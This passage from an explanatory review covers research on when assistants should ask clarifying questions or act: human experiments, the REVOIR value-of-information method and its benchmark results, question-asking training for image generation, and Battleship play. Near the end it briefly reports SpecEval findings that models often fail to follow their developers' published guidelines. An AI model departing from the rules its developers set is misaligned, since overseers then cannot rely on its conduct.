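With the long menu, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With the short menu, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list everything. The partial list was most popular when the menu was long and the customer was predictable.

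To explain this pattern, the researchers assigned a payoff to each answer. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and δ the penalty for listing everything.

| Answer | Customer wants the likelier kind (probability 1 − ε) | Customer wants the other kind (probability ε) |
|---|---|---|
| List the likelier kind | 1 | 0 |
| List the other kind | 0 | 1 |
| List everything | 1 − δ | 1 − δ |

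Listing the likelier kind is worth 1 − ε on average, and listing everything is worth 1 − δ. A bartender who knew the customer's taste would get 1. The expected regret of the better answer is therefore whichever of ε and δ is smaller, and the model predicts a question with probability

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · (min(ε, δ) − c)))

Here c is the regret at which people are equally likely to ask or answer, and τ is how sharply they respond to regret. The researchers estimated c at 0.18 and τ at 3.6 from people's choices, along with the values of ε and δ. A question is therefore more likely than not only if ε and δ are both above 0.18. Putting the average estimates into the formula gives these predictions:

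| Customer | Menu | ε | δ | Expected regret | Predicted chance of a question | Best answer without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Long | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% | List everything |
| Predictable | Long | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% | List the likelier kind |
| Unpredictable | Short | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% | List everything |
| Predictable | Short | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% | List everything |

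With the short menu, listing everything is so easy that the customer's taste hardly matters, and the predicted chance of a question is the same in both rows. The threshold is only approximate, since the 95% interval for c runs from 0.06 to 0.30. The model also did not predict that people who gave a partial list would favor the kind of drink the scenario had mentioned last.

Listing every drink is robust because it serves every customer, but it is a finished answer, like Alice's robot baking all three pies. The experiment had no option like making the crust.

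In the second experiment, 120 people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They rated how likely they were to open each cabinet, ask which one held the pots, or do something else. In some scenarios, a mistake had worse consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

Going from one option to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, but going from two to three made no difference. Ratings for acting fell by about 26 points with the second option and by another 8 with the third. The researchers conclude that any uncertainty makes people consider asking, while their willingness to act falls gradually. But people with three options had to divide their ratings among three actions, which may explain part of the second drop. When mistakes were more serious, the rating for asking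 rose by only about 4 points and the rating for acting fell by about 7.

Neither experiment varied the downside of asking. The researchers suggest doing so by adding time pressure, or a boss who might think less of an employee for asking.

### Estimating the value of a question

A language model can make a similar comparison if it can estimate how good each outcome would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning, that prompts a language model for these estimates. Suppose a user asks, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The user might mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. REVOIR then works as follows:

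1. The model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores into probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each possible meaning. The value of acting is the average rating minus a penalty for length, plus the expected benefit of a correction if the user can give one.
3. The model proposes five questions and imagines the user's reply to each one under every possible meaning. The value of asking is the average value of acting after these replies, minus penalties for the length of the question and the reply.
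4. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than acting. Otherwise it gives its answer.

The user sets a word budget for each message. Messages within the budget have no penalty. Above the budget, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the budget. With a budget of 50 words, a 60-word message has a penalty of 0.2.

Suppose the user means the 1947 film with probability 0.6, the remake with probability 0.3 and a television version with probability 0.1. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each further message from the user subtracts 0.2. If the user can't correct a wrong answer, answering now is worth 0.6 on average and asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct it, answering now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92, so REVOIR answers. Answering is better in this case because the user has to send a correction only 40% of the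 time but would always have to reply to a question.

This calculation adds no penalty for a wrong answer. That is reasonable for film trivia, but it would favor guessing too much if a wrong guess wasted ingredients.

### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who had one meaning in mind, and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the test the first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it up to five times.

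They compared REVOIR with several other methods:

- **Direct answering** never asks.
- **ReAct** lets a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and decide for itself whether to ask. A voting version generates several responses and follows the majority.
- **REIGN** is a version of REVOIR that uses information gain instead of the expected quality of the answer.
- **Entropy thresholding** keeps asking until the belief is concentrated enough.
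- **ReflectionDPO** fine-tunes a model to ask questions that would have helped it reach the right answer.

The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR and REIGN had budgets of 250 words for the assistant's messages and 125 for the user's.

| Method | Questions, answer final | Score, answer final | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
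| REVOIR | 4.43 | 0.551 | 2.23 | 1.32 | 0.567 |
| REIGN | 6.88 | 0.523 | 6.84 | 1.29 | 0.568 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| ReAct, 20 votes | 5.63 | 0.564 | 6.45 | 0.73 | 0.552 |
| ReflectionDPO | 3.28 | 0.451 | 4.14 | 0.83 | 0.493 |
| Direct answering | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked about half as many questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell from 4.43 to 3.54. The total rose for every other method that asked questions. REVOIR's total also fell at five of the six other word budgets and rose only at the smallest (100 and 50 words), from 1.94 to 2.24.

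REVOIR's advantage in this table is mostly that it needed fewer interventions from the user. When corrections were allowed, ReAct and REIGN scored as well as REVOIR but needed about 5 and 8 interventions, respectively. When corrections were not allowed, ReAct with 20 votes scored highest, but it generated and processed over three times as much text as REVOIR did at any budget.

A model that was given the right answer and restated it in its own words scored only 0.619, so there was little room to improve on direct answering, which scored 0.495. At the smallest word budget and with no corrections, REVOIR asked an average of 1.94 questions and scored 0.537, a gain over direct answering of about 0.022 per question. A user who would give up more than 0.022 in score to avoid a question would be better off with a direct answer.

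The results were clearer with the more capable models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini. When the answer was final, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct. REIGN and entropy thresholding scored nearly as high as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as it did.

More reasoning did not make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it responds. Above the low setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its scores improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they needed more information.

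With more than minimal reasoning, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly than with any of the methods that asked questions. When asked about Santa, it listed actors from four versions of the story, like a bartender listing every drink. The scoring didn't penalize long answers or irrelevant details, so covering several meanings didn't lower its score. By the logic of the bar experiment, a user might prefer a question to reading a much longer list.

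### Users who don't pay attention

In these tests, the simulated user gave a useful reply to every relevant question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a user who brushed off one clarifying question in five with a remark such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's model of the user didn't include such replies.

REVOIR still had the highest score with both Llama models when the answer was final. When corrections were possible, it had the highest score and the fewest interventions with the larger model. With the smaller one, it scored within 0.004 of REIGN and asked about half as many questions. In further tests with the smaller model, the researchers raised the share of dismissive replies as high as 90%. ReAct's scores fell noticeably, while those of REVOIR and REIGN stayed fairly steady.

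But the inattentive user never gave a false answer. A dismissive reply wastes a question but leaves the assistant's belief roughly unchanged, while a false answer can lead the assistant to make a mistake it would otherwise have avoided.

As a check on the simulated user, nine annotators also read conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulation in 72 of 89 cases. The annotators would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Several of those answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore give fewer corrections than REVOIR expects, partly because they miss mistakes.

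### Hidden preferences in a household

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to Alice's kitchen. An agent in a text-based household prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. A typical task is to make an omelet for breakfast. The score is the share of the user's preferences that the result satisfies.

REVOIR could use descriptions of other users as examples, but it had no special training for the task. The table gives average results for users who appeared in the examples or training data and for new users. The figures for the other methods come from the original ADAPT study.

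| Method | Satisfied, familiar users | Satisfied, new users | Questions, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 / 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3 / 2.4 |
| ReflectionDPO (fine-tuned) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2 / 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 / 0 |

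With examples, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned policy and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that asked 22 questions. Even an agent that knew every preference satisfied only about two thirds of them, so some failures came from planning or carrying out the task.

Much of REVOIR's success depended on how it represented its belief, because comparing asking with acting helped only when that belief was good enough. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference, such as 0.8 for non-dairy milk and 0.3 for drinks first. Another version uses the same rule for deciding whether to ask but assigns probabilities to complete sets of preferences. It satisfied only 33% to 36% without examples, about the same as ReAct, and 48% to 50% with them.

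REVOIR asked all its questions before it began to act, while the competing methods could ask at any point. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adopted this two-phase design, described earlier, because their method can't yet estimate the value of a question in the middle of a plan. REVOIR's higher scores don't show that asking everything first is better, because the methods also differed in how they represented beliefs and chose questions. The benchmark also favored early questions, because REVOIR subtracted only 0.0005 per question and the user was always available.

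Researchers would need to give two versions of the same agent the same questions to isolate the effect of timing, letting one ask only at the start and the other at any time. The experiments by Gulati and colleagues described earlier come closest, but they did not compare agents allowed to ask at different times.

### Training a model to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues compared asking with guessing in image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote the instructions for the image. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

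The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, it recovered 28% of the missing details when it could ask one question for each. Training raised this to 78%. Without questions, it recovered only 14% after training, about the same as before. Training had therefore improved its questions but not its guesses.

The assistant did not learn as well when to stop asking questions. It never had to decide this during training, because it always asked as many questions as there were missing details unless the user stopped answering. When the researchers later let it decide, it asked patient users an average of 1.86 fewer questions. Letting the trained assistants choose when to stop lowered the share of details they recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points across both types of user.

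The researchers also trained an assistant with impatient users, hoping it would learn to ask its most valuable questions first. In a conversation of up to ten questions, an impatient user had a 35% chance of answering five or fewer. But in tests with impatient users, this assistant recovered 66% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69%.

A study with 76 people compared the original model to the assistant trained with patient users. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions for as long as they wanted, up to 15. With the trained assistant, the final descriptions and images were closer to the photograph. Participants also answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, and finished each round in 440 seconds instead of 534.

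Each question required more work, though. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The total conversation grew from 195 to 267 words, so counting only the questions would understate the work the trained assistant required.

The assistant produced one image at the end of each round, and people couldn't ask it to change the result. The study therefore compares different ways of asking first, with a guess as the baseline. Many people would find it easier to say what is wrong with an image than to answer several questions in advance, but this experiment can't show which approach works better.

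### Asking or shooting

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied a cooperative version of Battleship. One player, the Captain, tries to hit ships hidden on an eight-by-eight board. The other player, the Spotter, can see the ships and answers yes-or-no questions. On each turn, the Captain either asks a question or fires at a square.

The board is hidden here, but both players know that the aim is to hit ships. The Captain's choice still resembles the robot's choice between asking Alice and serving a pie, because a miss also provides information.

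Grand and colleagues gave language models a rule for making this choice. Let p be the chance that the best available shot hits a ship, and p′ the expected chance after hearing the answer to the best question. The Captain should ask if

γ · p′ > p

where γ is a discount for losing a turn. Suppose the best shot has a 0.40 chance of hitting, and a question would raise this to 0.50. With γ = 0.9, asking is worth 0.45 and the Captain should ask. With γ = 0.7, it is worth 0.35 and the Captain should fire. With γ = 1, the Captain would ask any question expected to improve the next shot at all, however slightly.

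The rule looks only one turn ahead, so it leaves out what a miss would reveal and how an answer could help with later shots. The first omission may lead to too many questions in some positions, and the second to too few in others.

The Captain's other rules were to choose the question with the most information gain and to fire at the square most likely to contain a ship. Information gain is a better guide here than in Alice's kitchen because nearly every fact about the board helps with the task.

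The method also allows for mistakes by the Spotter. If the answer is wrong with probability e, and the Captain thinks a true "yes" has probability p_yes, the expected information gain is

H(e + (1 − 2e) · p_yes) − H(e)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. A perfectly answered question with even odds yields one bit. In the study, people answered 92.5% of questions correctly. At that error rate, the same question yields about 0.62 bits, so a mistake rate of only 7.5% removes over a third of the information.

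The researchers collected 126 games from 42 people. Some players alternated between asking and firing, while others gathered information before taking any shots. Pairs that asked more questions generally aimed better. This is only a correlation, and better players may have been more willing to ask.

Some language models from 2025 asked questions that gave no information because the Captain could already have worked out the answers. These made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions, and choosing questions by information gain nearly eliminated them. With all the new methods combined, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. It also beat GPT-5, then a leading model, in 67% of games at about 1% of the cost. These win rates reflect better questions and better shots, as well as the rule for deciding whether to ask or shoot.

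The improvement carried over to Guess Who?, a game in which players identify a hidden character by asking questions. The new methods raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 28. Neither game includes a robust step like making the crust.

### Published rules for deployed assistants

AI companies leave much of the choice between asking and acting to their models' judgment. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told assistants to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user’s intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate." This is close to the value-of-information test. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for "good judgment in situations their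 instructions don’t explicitly address." According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want, which could make some questions unnecessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Anthropic similarly favors "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules" in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested older models against their developers' own guidelines, using each developer's models as judges, and found average compliance of 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.
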